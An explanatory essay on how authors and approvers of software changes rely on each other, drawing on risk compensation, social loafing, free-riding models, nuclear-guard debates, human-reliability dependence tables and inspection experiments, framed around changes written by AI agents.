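# How authors and approvers of software changes come to rely on each other, and what happens when the author is an AI agent

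## What a second person is meant to add, and how people respond to being checked

Many organisations that run software require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. A change is any proposed edit to code, configuration or data that will affect a running system, from a new feature to a longer timeout. The author writes and submits the change, and the approver must consent to it. The author usually submits it as a pull request, which bundles the edit with a description so that others can read and comment on it before anyone merges it into the shared code. Hospitals do much the same when two nurses work out a drug dose, as do screening programmes when two radiologists read one mammogram. Two people should miss less than one, but each may do less because the other is there. That risk takes a new form when the author is an agent, an AI system that writes, tests and submits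 changes in several steps, while everyone presumes that the human approver is the real safeguard.

For example, a payment service sometimes gets no answer from a bank, so an engineer edits one line to raise the number of retries from one to three. As the author, the engineer should work out what else depends on that number, run the existing tests, add one for the new behaviour and explain the reason for the change in the description. The approver should read the line and the explanation, ask whether a payment that the bank did receive might now go through more than once, and withhold approval until the answer is satisfactory.

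Google has published a detailed account of its code review practice. For nearly every change, the author uploads a snapshot of the edit with a description, reads it over, and sends it to one or more reviewers. They comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default. By giving it, the reviewer certifies that the code does what the author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Some changes also need approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone trained in the conventions of the programming language, though one reviewer often fills all three roles.

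### The arithmetic of two checks

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the calculation behind such rules. If one inspector has a 70% chance of spotting a faulty component, adding a second inspector of equal skill who works independently raises the chance that at least one of them spots it to 91%, and adding a third raises it to 97.3%. In software, the author's own testing and rereading count as the first inspection. At the same detection rate, the author misses 30 of 100 defects, and the approver misses 9 of those 30.

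What matters to users is the residual risk, the chance that a change has a defect that neither the author nor the approver has caught. If one change in ten starts out with a defect, the author's checking alone leaves a residual risk of 3%, and the approver reduces it to 0.9%, which is well worth the effort of one more reading.

The bargain rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the author and the approver make independent errors. If both of them believe that the bank discards duplicate requests, the approver of the payment change will overlook the same problem the author did. The second reading adds nothing where their mistakes coincide. In some fields the second person can work without seeing what the first one found, which is called a blinded second check. Code review is inherently non-blinded, because the approver starts from the author's edit and usually from the author's explanation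 of why it is right. Cymek notes that people who do the same task in turn are rarely independent in practice, which makes the real gain from a second check hard to judge.

The figure of 9 also depends on effort staying the same. The author must miss 30% whether or not an approver will check the change, and the approver must miss 30% whether or not a competent author has already checked it. If each relaxed enough to miss half, 25 defects in 100 would get through, hardly better than the 30 that a careful author would miss alone. This could happen without anyone being lazy. Google describes review as one of several layers of defence and concludes that it need not be perfect to be useful. That is true, but the people responsible for every other layer can reason the same way.

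### Less care behind a protection

One such response is what economists call risk compensation, which means taking less care because a protection makes carelessness less dangerous. In the best-known case, the US government made a group of car safety features compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman compared actual road deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and found no reduction. The rules saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman attributed this to drivers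 taking less care because they had less to fear from a crash.

When the statistical model behind the estimate accounts for the part that motorcycles played and drops some badly chosen proxy measures, it shows that the rules did reduce deaths. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work", but maintains in a short interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that critics accept the idea of an offsetting response and argue only about its size. That slightly overstates the support for the idea, because no offset appeared in some comparisons. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%, while it barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Drivers' speeds, following distances and behaviour at amber lights and left turns then changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders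 slowed down on expressways.

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, went much further than Peltzman and claimed that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members aim for. As the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains the theory, people arrive at this target by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of safe and unsafe behaviour. They then become more or less cautious as the danger around them changes, and losses return to roughly their previous level. If the theory held for software, requiring an approver would not change the number of defects that reach users. Only a change in what people stood to gain or lose from carelessness would reduce it.

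Some evidence fits the theory. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, road deaths dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. In Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often over three years as otherwise identical taxis without them. But US road deaths per head more than halved between the start of regulation and 2012, mostly because of vehicle standards. A defender of the theory can reply that people's target level of risk must have changed, but the theory explains very little if the target can be adjusted to fit any result. Across the many settings researchers have examined since, people do seem to offset part of a protection's benefit by taking more risk, but generally less than half.

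An approver is to the author of a change what a seat belt is to a driver. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, since approval still helps if the author's reduced care offsets only part of its benefit. But a seat belt holds just as firmly however fast the driver goes, while an approver is another person who may also become less careful.

### Less effort in company

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, produced it in a laboratory at New York University. A student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the strains of college life with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. The other voices were recordings. In one recording, a student mentioned being prone to seizures, then on a second turn began to stammer, begged for help, choked, and went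 silent after about two minutes. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the real student could not tell what any other listener was doing. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were.

Whether anyone helps matters more to a victim than what each listener does. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one listener helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where n is the number of listeners and P is the chance that any one of them helps. The same formula applied to the inspectors, except that here P falls as n rises. Using the rates for the end of the fit, the chance of help is about 85% with one, two or five listeners, so the additional listeners made no difference by then. During the first minute, the victim was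 considerably more likely to get help with one or two listeners than with five.

The experiment was small, with 13 students each in the largest and smallest groups and 26 in the middle one. The difference in speed between students who thought they were alone and those who thought they had one companion was not statistically significant, and most approvals involve only two people. In code review, unlike in the experiment, the author also knows who the approver is. A request sent to five colleagues, any one of whom may approve it, is closer to the experiment. Two findings apply more easily to code review. Darley and Latané point out that people who cannot see what others are doing can suppose that somebody has already acted, and an approver seldom sees how thoroughly the author tested. Their students also said that knowing about the other listeners had not affected what they did, which suggests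 that asking authors and approvers whether they rely on each other is a poor way to find out.

Those students had to choose whether to act. Most approvers do act, in that they open the change and read at least some of it, but how hard they look may vary. The relevant effect here is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could, sometimes alone and sometimes together. Pairs made 71% as much noise as the sum of their members' solo performances, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

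Part of that shortfall occurs because sound waves interfere with one another and people do not shout in perfect time. To isolate effort, Latané and colleagues ran a second experiment in which students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of loud shouting. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed they had one companion, and at 74% when they believed they had five. Reduced effort accounted for about half of the total shortfall. Most of the drop in effort came with the first companion, which is a concern for a safeguard that adds one person.

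Whether the result extends to checking depends partly on why people hold back. Latané and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Participants might expect others to slack and decline to do more than their share, they might aim for enough noise instead of the most they could make, or they might hold back because nobody can tell one person's contribution from another's and so assign credit or blame for it. The researchers doubted the second explanation because the experimenters kept demanding maximum volume. It seems much more plausible for an approver, since nobody asks approvers to look as hard as possible, and what counts as enough may well shrink once somebody competent has already looked. The third explanation applies only partly, because a code review records who wrote the change and who approved it, but not how closely the approver read it. Later research, summarised by Cymek,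 found more loafing when a partner performs well and when contributions duplicate each other, and a second check is meant to duplicate the first.

### More care under scrutiny

A second person can also make people work harder. People may take more care when they know someone will judge their work, which is called the accountability effect. Google says that having to send a change for review makes authors take "a little extra care". Engineers who would have left some tests for later finish them first, and they read the change once more before sending it. Google bases this on long experience, not measurement, and an engineer could just as well leave the tests unfinished and see whether the reviewer objects. Still, it agrees with the shouting experiments, in which people made less effort when nobody could identify their individual contribution. The effect should be stronger for the author than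 for the approver, because somebody reads every change the author submits, while hardly anyone checks the approver's review unless something breaks.

A low opinion of the author may keep the approver alert. Social compensation means working harder because one expects a partner to do badly. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation*, tested the hypothesis that people who expect poor work from their partners will try harder in a group than alone, the reverse of loafing. A later article, *Social Compensation*, questioned the evidence. Earlier experiments had compared people working on a joint result with people working side by side on separate ones, and the two arrangements may have differed in how easily participants could compare their performance with a partner's. Some of the extra effort might then have come from that comparison rather than from a wish to help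 the group.

This effect matters a good deal once an agent writes the change, because an organisation that presumes its agents are careless is relying on approvers to compensate. Complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right, counteracts the effect. An approver can easily hold both attitudes towards the same agent, thinking it careless in general but also that its last forty changes were fine.

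Which of these effects wins depends on their sizes, which can't be inferred from their definitions. An author's care depends on whether expecting a critical reader has a stronger effect than expecting someone else to catch mistakes. An approver's effort depends on whether they trust or suspect the author, and on how long any suspicion lasts through a run of good changes. The combined result also depends on how each responds to what they guess about the other. An approver who skims a careful author's work may miss few mistakes, but the same skimming will miss many more if the author has started relying on the approver to catch them.

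## How much safety is left when each side counts on the other

We can calculate how much safety is left, rather than guess, if both people take exactly as much care as is worth their while. Cheng (2005) did this calculation in *Redundancy and Reliability* for a team of any size whose members all watch the same system for errors, so it covers an author and an approver as a team of two.

A change contains a defect with probability p. The author lets the defect through with probability m₁ and the approver with probability m₂, so the residual risk is p × m₁ × m₂. Care takes time and effort, and c(m) is what it costs a person to bring their own miss rate down to m. Someone who never looks has a miss rate of 1 and pays nothing, and each further reduction is harder than the last. If a defect reaches production, the author loses B₁ and the approver loses B₂, perhaps in the form of a night spent on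 repairs or an awkward conversation with a manager. The author picks the miss rate that makes this total as small as possible:

p × m₁ × m₂ × B₁ + c(m₁)

The first term is the expected loss and the second is the cost of care. It pays the author to take more care until the next small improvement costs as much as it saves. If −c′(m₁) stands for the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more small reduction in the miss rate, that point comes where

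p × m₂ × B₁ = −c′(m₁)

An author who works alone faces the same equation with m₂ = 1. Adding an approver who misses a third of defects cuts the value of the author's care to a third of what it was, because the approver catches two thirds of the defects the author lets through before they do harm. The author then takes less care, and so does the approver, who faces the same equation with the roles reversed. Cheng proves that each person's miss rate rises with every member who joins the team.

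Whether the second person still helps depends on how far they both relax. Suppose that they have the same costs, stand to lose the same B and settle on the same miss rate m. Multiplying both sides of the equation by m and dividing by B gives

p × m² = m × (−c′(m)) / B

The left-hand side is the residual risk. For a lone checker, the residual risk is p × m, which equals the same right-hand expression with a lower m. Adding the approver therefore reduces the risk only if the miss rate times the marginal cost falls as the miss rate rises. In Cheng's terms, the elasticity of marginal cost must exceed 1, meaning that a 1% rise in the miss rate must lower the marginal cost of care by more than 1%. In practice, the last stretch of thoroughness has to be much harder than the stretch before it. Easing off slightly then saves so much effort that neither person has a reason to ease off further.

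### Two people with equal costs

The following examples use illustrative numbers, not measured ones. One change in five starts out with a defect, so p = 0.2. A defect in production causes each person a loss of 100, in the same units as the cost of care.

The first case uses a cost of −k ln m, where m is the miss rate and k scales the cost of care. Each halving of the miss rate then adds the same cost. The marginal cost is k/m, its elasticity is exactly 1, and the residual risk is k/B however many people check. With k = 1, an author working alone misses 5% of defects and leaves a risk of 0.01. With an approver, each person misses about 22%, and the risk is still 0.01. If both had kept to 5%, it would have been 0.0005. The total cost of care also stays the same, at about 3 for the lone author and 1.5 each for the pair. The approval rule therefore moves half of the author's work to the approver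 without reducing the risk.

Varian, an economist at Berkeley, reached the same result by another route in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He had in mind programmers and system administrators whose combined effort keeps a computer system running. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort and everyone is alike, adding people leaves total effort unchanged, but the best total for the group rises because more people suffer when the system fails.

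Now let the cost be k(1/m − 1), again with k = 1, so that each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the one before. The elasticity is 2, which meets Cheng's condition. A lone author misses 22% of defects, which leaves a risk of about 0.045. With an approver, each misses 37% and the risk falls to 0.027. If both worked as hard as the lone author, it would fall to 0.010, so about half of the expected reduction remains. Their combined effort is slightly less than the lone author's.

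Cheng concludes that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one, and an elasticity below 1 allows this. For example, an effort curve of 4(1 − √m) has an elasticity of one half. A lone author then leaves a risk of 0.002, while two people who settle on equal miss rates leave 0.009. (Cheng excludes this curve by assuming that perfect checking takes infinite effort, but a curve can satisfy that assumption and still have an elasticity below 1 over part of its range.) However, equal shares are unstable wherever the elasticity is below 1. If the approver slackens a little, the author's best reply is to take more care, which lets the approver slacken further, until the author does all the checking and the risk is back at 0.002. The loss of reliability therefore seems less of a worry than Cheng's conclusion suggests.

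Shared blame is a more plausible way for a second person to do harm. Cheng assumes that every member of the team suffers the full punishment for a failure. If the author and the approver each expect to bear only half of it, adding the approver cuts B from 100 to 50. With logarithmic costs, the risk doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. With the steeper costs of the second example, it falls only from 0.045 to 0.043, so nearly all of the gain disappears. Diffusion of responsibility would have much the same effect, since the risk depends on how much of the loss each person feels is theirs.

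### Who ends up doing the work

Taking care rarely requires the same effort from authors and approvers. The author may have spent all day in the code, while the approver must first work out what it does. Suppose the costs are still logarithmic and the loss B is still 100, but k is 1 for the author and 2 for the approver. Each of them stops taking care once the residual risk is down to their own k/B, which is 0.01 for the author and 0.02 for the approver. If both choose without seeing what the other does, the author brings the risk down to 0.01, and the approver adds no care because that is below the approver's threshold.

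Varian shows that this is the general pattern when efforts add up. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides. That person may not be the one who can do the work at the lowest cost. If the approver is on call for the service and would lose 400 from a failure, the approver will tolerate a risk of only 2/400, or 0.005, and so does all the checking at twice the author's cost. They would be jointly better off if the author did the checking and continued until the risk fell to 0.002.

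So far neither person has seen the other's choice. In code review the author goes first, which makes matters worse. If the author does nothing, the approver who loses 100 will bring the risk down to 0.02, and the author's expected loss is 2. If the author does all the checking, the effort is about 3 and the expected loss is 1, for a total of about 4. The author therefore does nothing, and the risk is twice what it would be if there were no approver and the author did the checking alone. Doing half the work would not help the author either, because the approver would do less.

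A more reluctant approver can be safer. As the approver's k rises from 2 towards 4, the risk rises towards 0.04. In this range, the author can exploit the approver, who is fairly willing to do the job but not very good at it. Above about 4, the author does worse by leaving the job to the approver than by doing it, so the author does the job again and the risk drops to 0.01.

Varian proves that when reliability depends on total effort, people who choose their effort in turn never produce more reliability than people who choose at the same time, and often produce less. If they do take turns, reliability is highest when the person with less to gain from it, relative to the burden of the work, goes first. The author always goes before the approver, so a team can get this order by choosing an approver who has more at stake than the author, relative to the burden of reviewing.

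The logarithmic cost is one of two features of the example that exaggerate the effect, because it pushes people to extremes. With the steeper costs of the second example and k = 1 for both, an author who goes first still does some of the checking and misses 58% of defects, while the approver misses 29%. The risk is 0.034, compared with 0.027 when they choose at the same time and 0.045 for the author alone. The approver is still worth having, but does most of the checking.

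The other is that the approver can see how much care the author took. An author can exploit an approver only if the approver notices the shortfall and makes up for it. If testing leaves no trace, going first gives the author no advantage, and we return to the case where the author does the work and the risk is 0.01. But that requires each of them to guess correctly what the other will do. If the author does nothing, expecting the approver to look, and the approver does nothing, assuming the author tested, the risk is the full 0.2. Neither would choose this if they knew what the other was doing, but it is an ordinary misunderstanding, and the result is far worse than any outcome in which they guess correctly.

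Fining the author for failures does not always make the author do the work. Varian's remedy for free riding is to fine the person who can prevent failures most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, a fine of 100 raises the author's loss to 200. If the two choose at the same time, the author reduces the risk to 0.005, the best level for the pair. If the author goes first, the author's expected cost is 4 for doing nothing and about 4.7 for doing everything, so the author still leaves the work to the approver. An author with nothing to lose, as an agent might be, would do nothing in either case.

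This free riding requires that one person's care can replace the other's. Varian also considers the opposite case, the weakest link, in which reliability depends on whoever makes less effort. Neither person can then make up for the other's shortfall, so the less motivated one sets the level for both. Parts of code review work this way. If the approver can judge the retry change only from the author's account of how the bank treats repeated requests, a poor account limits what even a very careful reading can find. An author who wants the change to be safe then has a reason to explain it well, however good the approver is.

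### The argument about guards

The best-known dispute about whether extra checkers can backfire concerns armed guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Any new guard might be working with the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the whole force. Guards might also shirk because they expected others to act, and managers who felt well protected might take on more dangerous work. Sagan called this last response overcompensation, and it amounts to risk compensation by an organisation.

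Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but objected to the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn pointed out that if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks at a much higher effectiveness than in Sagan's model and then declines only slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the force quickly approaches 100% effectiveness. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not think six guards are useless.

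The choice of model matters much less for a pair. If two guards fail independently, their combined effectiveness is 84% under Sagan's assumption and 87% or 92% under Bunn's alternatives, compared with 94% if neither reduces their effort. A lone guard is 75% effective, so adding a second helps even in Sagan's pessimistic model, where a third adds nothing. This is somewhat reassuring if a rule requires one approver, but less so if it requires several. However, none of these percentages comes from data. The models also assume that both guards reduce their effort by a fixed amount, whereas an author who goes first may be able to shift most of the work onto the approver.

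Bunn gives reasons why extra people might also make each person more effective. Guards who think they are hopelessly outnumbered may run away, while a larger force might stand and fight. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger, so Bunn proposes measuring the net effect in the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. But guards know when a mock attack is under way, so they are unlikely to shirk during one.

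*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) instead simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, managers who think security is too low hire guards until the gap closes. Shirking on its own made the system wasteful but didn't make it backfire, because enough extra guards eventually made up for the lost effort. That result depends largely on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness falls to 0.7 when the force is 1.2 times its normal size and to 0.55 when it is at least twice its normal size, but no further. If the normal force is ten guards, twelve do the work of 8.4 at full effort, but twenty do the work of 11. A model in which effort never falls below 55% cannot produce Sagan's collapse. An organisation also can't normally fix a weak review by adding ten more approvers, the way the simulated managers add guards.

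Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but it kept the system close to the point where something else could. In software, overcompensation would mean larger or bolder changes, which raise p. With the steeper costs used earlier, and both people choosing at the same time, doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the residual risk from 0.027 to 0.034. The risk rises less than p does because both people check harder when defects are more common, which they can do only if they notice that the changes have become riskier.

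The infiltrator, a single fault that disables every guard at once, made the simulated system backfire, and shirking then made it worse. Most software teams don't need to worry about infiltrators among their approvers, but they have a milder version of the problem, in which one false belief misleads both the author and the approver.

### When the approver repeats the author's mistake

Multiplying m₁ by m₂ still assumes that errors are independent, which engineers who assess nuclear power plants stopped assuming decades ago. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next person's. The second person's miss rate moves from its ordinary value, m, towards 1 by about 5% of the distance for low dependence, 15% for moderate and 50% for high. The table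 applies their formulas to an author and an approver who would each miss 30% of defects on their own.

| Dependence | Approver's miss rate for defects the author missed | Value when m = 0.3 | Defects in 100 that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 0.30 | 9 |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 0.335 | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 0.40 | 12 |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 0.65 | about 20 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 30 |

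Dependence raises the miss rate most for the best checkers. Someone who would miss 1% of defects working independently misses about 15% of a colleague's mistakes at moderate dependence and about 50% at high dependence. Past a certain point, a more skilled approver hardly helps, because shared errors account for nearly all the defects that get through.

Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions by judgement. They first tried spacing the levels evenly, at 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped this because the jump from zero to low dependence looked much too large. They describe the replacements as interim values. Yang and Park have since set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method).

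Choosing a level also takes judgement, which Swain and Guttmann illustrate with a person checking their own tax return. Re-adding a column of figures in the same direction is highly dependent on the first attempt, while adding it from the bottom up is much less so. After a day's wait, the arithmetic is practically independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way as before. Whaley and Kelly (2012) explain the difference in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers a later method for nuclear plants. A slip by someone who understands the situation does not make another error more likely, but a mistaken understanding does, and it persists until new information forces people to reconsider.

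In the payment example, an author who types 30 retries instead of 3 has made a slip, and the approver has a good chance of catching it. The false belief about duplicate requests is a mistake, and the approver may pick it up from the description of the change. Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities, which describes two engineers on one team fairly well. Whaley and Kelly add that dependence is likely when a checker has no form to follow and knows and trusts the person whose work they are checking.

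Dependence also changes the incentives. An approver who tends to repeat the author's mistakes gains less from reviewing carefully, and so has less reason to do it. The author then can't rely on the review as much. In the logarithmic example with equal costs, high dependence leads the approver to do nothing and the author to do everything, and the risk is again 0.01.

Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that a checker could make matters worse by encouraging the first person to be careless, and they say they know of no such case in the type of work they cover. They estimate that a routine checker with a written procedure misses 10% of errors, so the first person would have to become ten times as error-prone to cancel the benefit. They based that estimate on factory inspection and weapons production because they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. It also depends on the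 checker staying alert, and they warn that a checker who believes an operator is reliable often misses even an obvious error. For a pair in which one person reads out the instructions and also checks the other's work, they assume that the checker misses half of the errors, so the other person would only have to become twice as error-prone to cancel the benefit. In the logarithmic example with equal costs, each person's miss rate rises by a factor of about 4.5.

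### What the calculation leaves out

In these models, people care about a defect only if it reaches production. Real authors also mind when a colleague finds a mistake in their work, because it hurts their pride and their reputation. Suppose the author loses 100 in embarrassment when the approver catches a defect, the same as when one reaches production. The author then loses 100 for every missed defect, whatever the approver does, and has no reason to be less careful. With the steeper costs, the author again misses only 22% of defects. In response, the approver takes less care and misses 47% instead of 37%, but the residual risk still falls from 0.027 to 0.021.

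Embarrassment on that scale is probably rare. Milder embarrassment would have a similar but smaller effect, and it is one way the accountability effect could offset free riding.

The models also require knowledge that people do not have. Nobody knows the chance that a particular change is defective, and few people know their own miss rate, let alone a colleague's. Much of what authors and approvers do is habit. An author who learned to test thoroughly before the team had an approval rule may keep doing so for years, and an approver may spend the same ten minutes on every change, whoever wrote it. Such habits can preserve most of the benefit of a second check for a long time, but they can also hide its loss. An approver who began skimming when the authors were careful may keep skimming after those authors leave.

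## Experiments and hospital studies on which checker relaxes

Experiments that measure the first and second checkers separately have mostly found that the first works about as hard as someone working alone, or slightly harder, while the second sometimes eases off. How much the second eases off depends on what they can see of the first one's work and how good it looks. Varian's model predicts instead that the first checker will leave most of the work to the second.

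### Two inspectors and one set of images

Cymek asked people to search simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and to ignore the letter F, which stood for harmless tissue that looks similar. Participants sharpened parts of each blurred image by moving a small window over it with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the image they uncovered and how long they took. Targets were rare, as tumours are in real screening, with 36 in 320 images. The frame around the images changed colour when a participant took too long, but they could keep searching.

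Some participants worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, although their computers were not connected. They had to log in together with their supposed partner, and second inspectors then waited about eight minutes for the first batch of images. Cymek later combined the results from the two positions to see what a pair would have found.

The first experiment was blinded, so neither inspector could see the other's marks, and Cymek told both that only their combined result would count. Neither inspector held back, although the shouting experiments of Latané and colleagues suggest that people do so in this sort of arrangement. First, second and solo inspectors took about the same time per image and uncovered between 87% and 90% of its area. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two independent solo inspectors would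 together have found about 64%, so the pairs got the full benefit expected from a second inspector. They also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per pair over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for a person working alone.

The experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only large differences in effort between groups, and a little loafing may have gone unnoticed. But first and second inspectors each found slightly more targets than solo inspectors did, which makes serious loafing unlikely.

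In the second experiment, which was non-blinded, Cymek told first inspectors that their partner would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted but presented as their partner's. The scripted partner marked every target in the first three quarters of the images with no false alarms, then missed all nine targets in the last quarter, as a good colleague might when tired. The table gives the average for each position.

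| Measure | First inspector | Solo inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 8.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Image area uncovered | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Targets found, out of 9 in the last quarter | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

First inspectors spent significantly longer on each image than second inspectors (p = 0.007). They also spent longer than solo inspectors, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The difference between second and solo inspectors was not significant, so the experiment did not show loafing. About two thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than solo inspectors. This fits the accountability effect, because only the first inspector expected a partner to see the results.

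The groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered or the number of targets they found. But second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, perhaps because they wanted to be surer before marking something that an apparently faultless partner had not. An approver who thinks highly of the author might not mention a doubt for the same reason.

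When the scripted partner lapsed in the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many of the unmarked targets as solo inspectors did. If anything, they uncovered slightly more of each image than before, probably because they had noticed the misses. Pairs found 67% of the targets in that quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone. However, the scripted partner had been far better than a real one until then. Actual first inspectors found 45% of the targets, and Cymek suggests that people whose partner misses that many might search harder to compensate.

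Even a motivated second inspector may become less effective, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For three quarters of this experiment, second inspectors had nothing left to find, because their partner had already marked all 27 targets. The better the first inspector is, the rarer the remaining errors are and the easier they are to miss. Anyone who approves a careful author's changes has the same difficulty.

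### When the first person seems reliable

A 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey shows the clearest drop in effort. Participants in a simulation of chemical production did three tasks at once, one of which was to check the quality of the chemicals, either alone or in a pair. Cymek reports that neither member of a pair checked less when the first person's ratings were hidden. When second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked substantially less than people working alone, but first checkers did not. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, add that these second checkers checked less often as they learned that their partner made almost no mistakes, and so missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked. The pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

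Cymek suspects that second checkers relaxed more here than in the image search because they had other work to do. If so, code approvers may relax more too, since most interrupt their own work to read a colleague's change. But the second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the parallel task, for which they alone were responsible. This suggests that they were not just too busy, and they seem to have decided that another check was not worth much.

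The two experiments also differed in how much work it took to verify a partner's findings. A mark on an image showed exactly where to look, but a rating of "deficient" didn't show what was wrong with the chemical, so the second checker had to go through every measurement. People who saw marks relaxed less than people who saw ratings, although Cymek had thought marks might make loafing easier because people could look at the marked spots and skim the rest. The experiments differed in so many other ways that we can't tell whether the marks contributed to this result.

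Reading a document for errors is closer to code review than either of these tasks. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) found that people spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. Conte and Jacobs explain this in terms of accountability, which a backup can either strengthen or obscure. They found that accountability could make people more accurate and more willing to spend time on the task.

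A good reputation alone may not make the second person relax. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had people look for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component. In one experiment, participants who believed that somebody else would inspect the same images after them worked as hard as people working alone. In another, Bertović told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced, and told others only that another person had gone first. The predecessor had found just 66% of the flaws. Bertović expected the first group to withdraw effort, but they did not, and the second inspectors performed better, not worse. Cymek's summary of this experiment reports no difference in detection between the two groups. On either account, the mistakes people saw for themselves influenced them more than what they had heard about their partner.

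Approvers may not correct a mistaken opinion of an author so quickly. Bertović's second inspectors could find a missed crack within minutes, but a defect in a software change may take months to show up, and by then the approver may not connect it with the author's testing.

Williams and Karau found that people can work harder with a weak partner than they do alone. In three experiments, people listed ideas either for a joint total or for individual scores. Those who expected little from their partner, for instance because he had said he would not try hard, produced more when they worked for the joint total. The extra effort disappeared when the task seemed unimportant. Approvers rarely get such a warning and usually have to infer an author's carelessness from mistakes, which they will notice less often once they start to skim.

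### Two people watching at once

Most approvals happen in sequence, but some teams ask two approvers to review the same change without waiting for each other. The closest experiments involve people who monitor an automated system together. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants worked alone or with a partner on several tasks, including cross-checking an automatic process. When partners expected only the team's performance to count, each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person.

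If two people each find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and they overlook failures independently, the pair should still find more than one person working alone, unless that person would catch nearly 90% or more. Cymek's result therefore suggests that reduced effort may not be the only problem with such pairs. Both people may also tend to overlook the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to show the pair's advantage.

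Participants who expected feedback on their own performance behaved much like people working alone, and their pairs did find more failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar experiment, in which people who shared the monitoring cross-checked less and missed unexpected failures more often. Expecting individual feedback reduced the effect there too. In two aviation studies that Cymek summarises, two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did, although neither study measured effort directly.

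These results are worse than those for people who check in turn. When two people watch at the same time, neither has a finished result to judge, and each can assume the other is watching more closely. Two people who review a software change at the same time are in much the same position, unless they talk to each other or divide the change between them.

### How much people hold back in general

*Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined 622 comparisons between the effort people make in a team and the effort they make alone, covering 320,632 participants, and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. People made more effort in some arrangements and less in others, so we can't assume that working together reduces an author's or an approver's effort by a standard amount.

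Three conditions influenced the result: whether the team could do without a person's contribution, whether people could compare their performance with that of others, and whether anyone could evaluate it. These conditions fit the difference between the two positions fairly well, since second inspectors who follow a nearly perfect partner add little to the team's result and have less reason to expect anyone to evaluate their work. Torka and colleagues also expected the meaningfulness of the task to matter, as it did for Williams and Karau, but found no such effect. Reviewers may therefore give a change a half-hearted review even when they know it is important.

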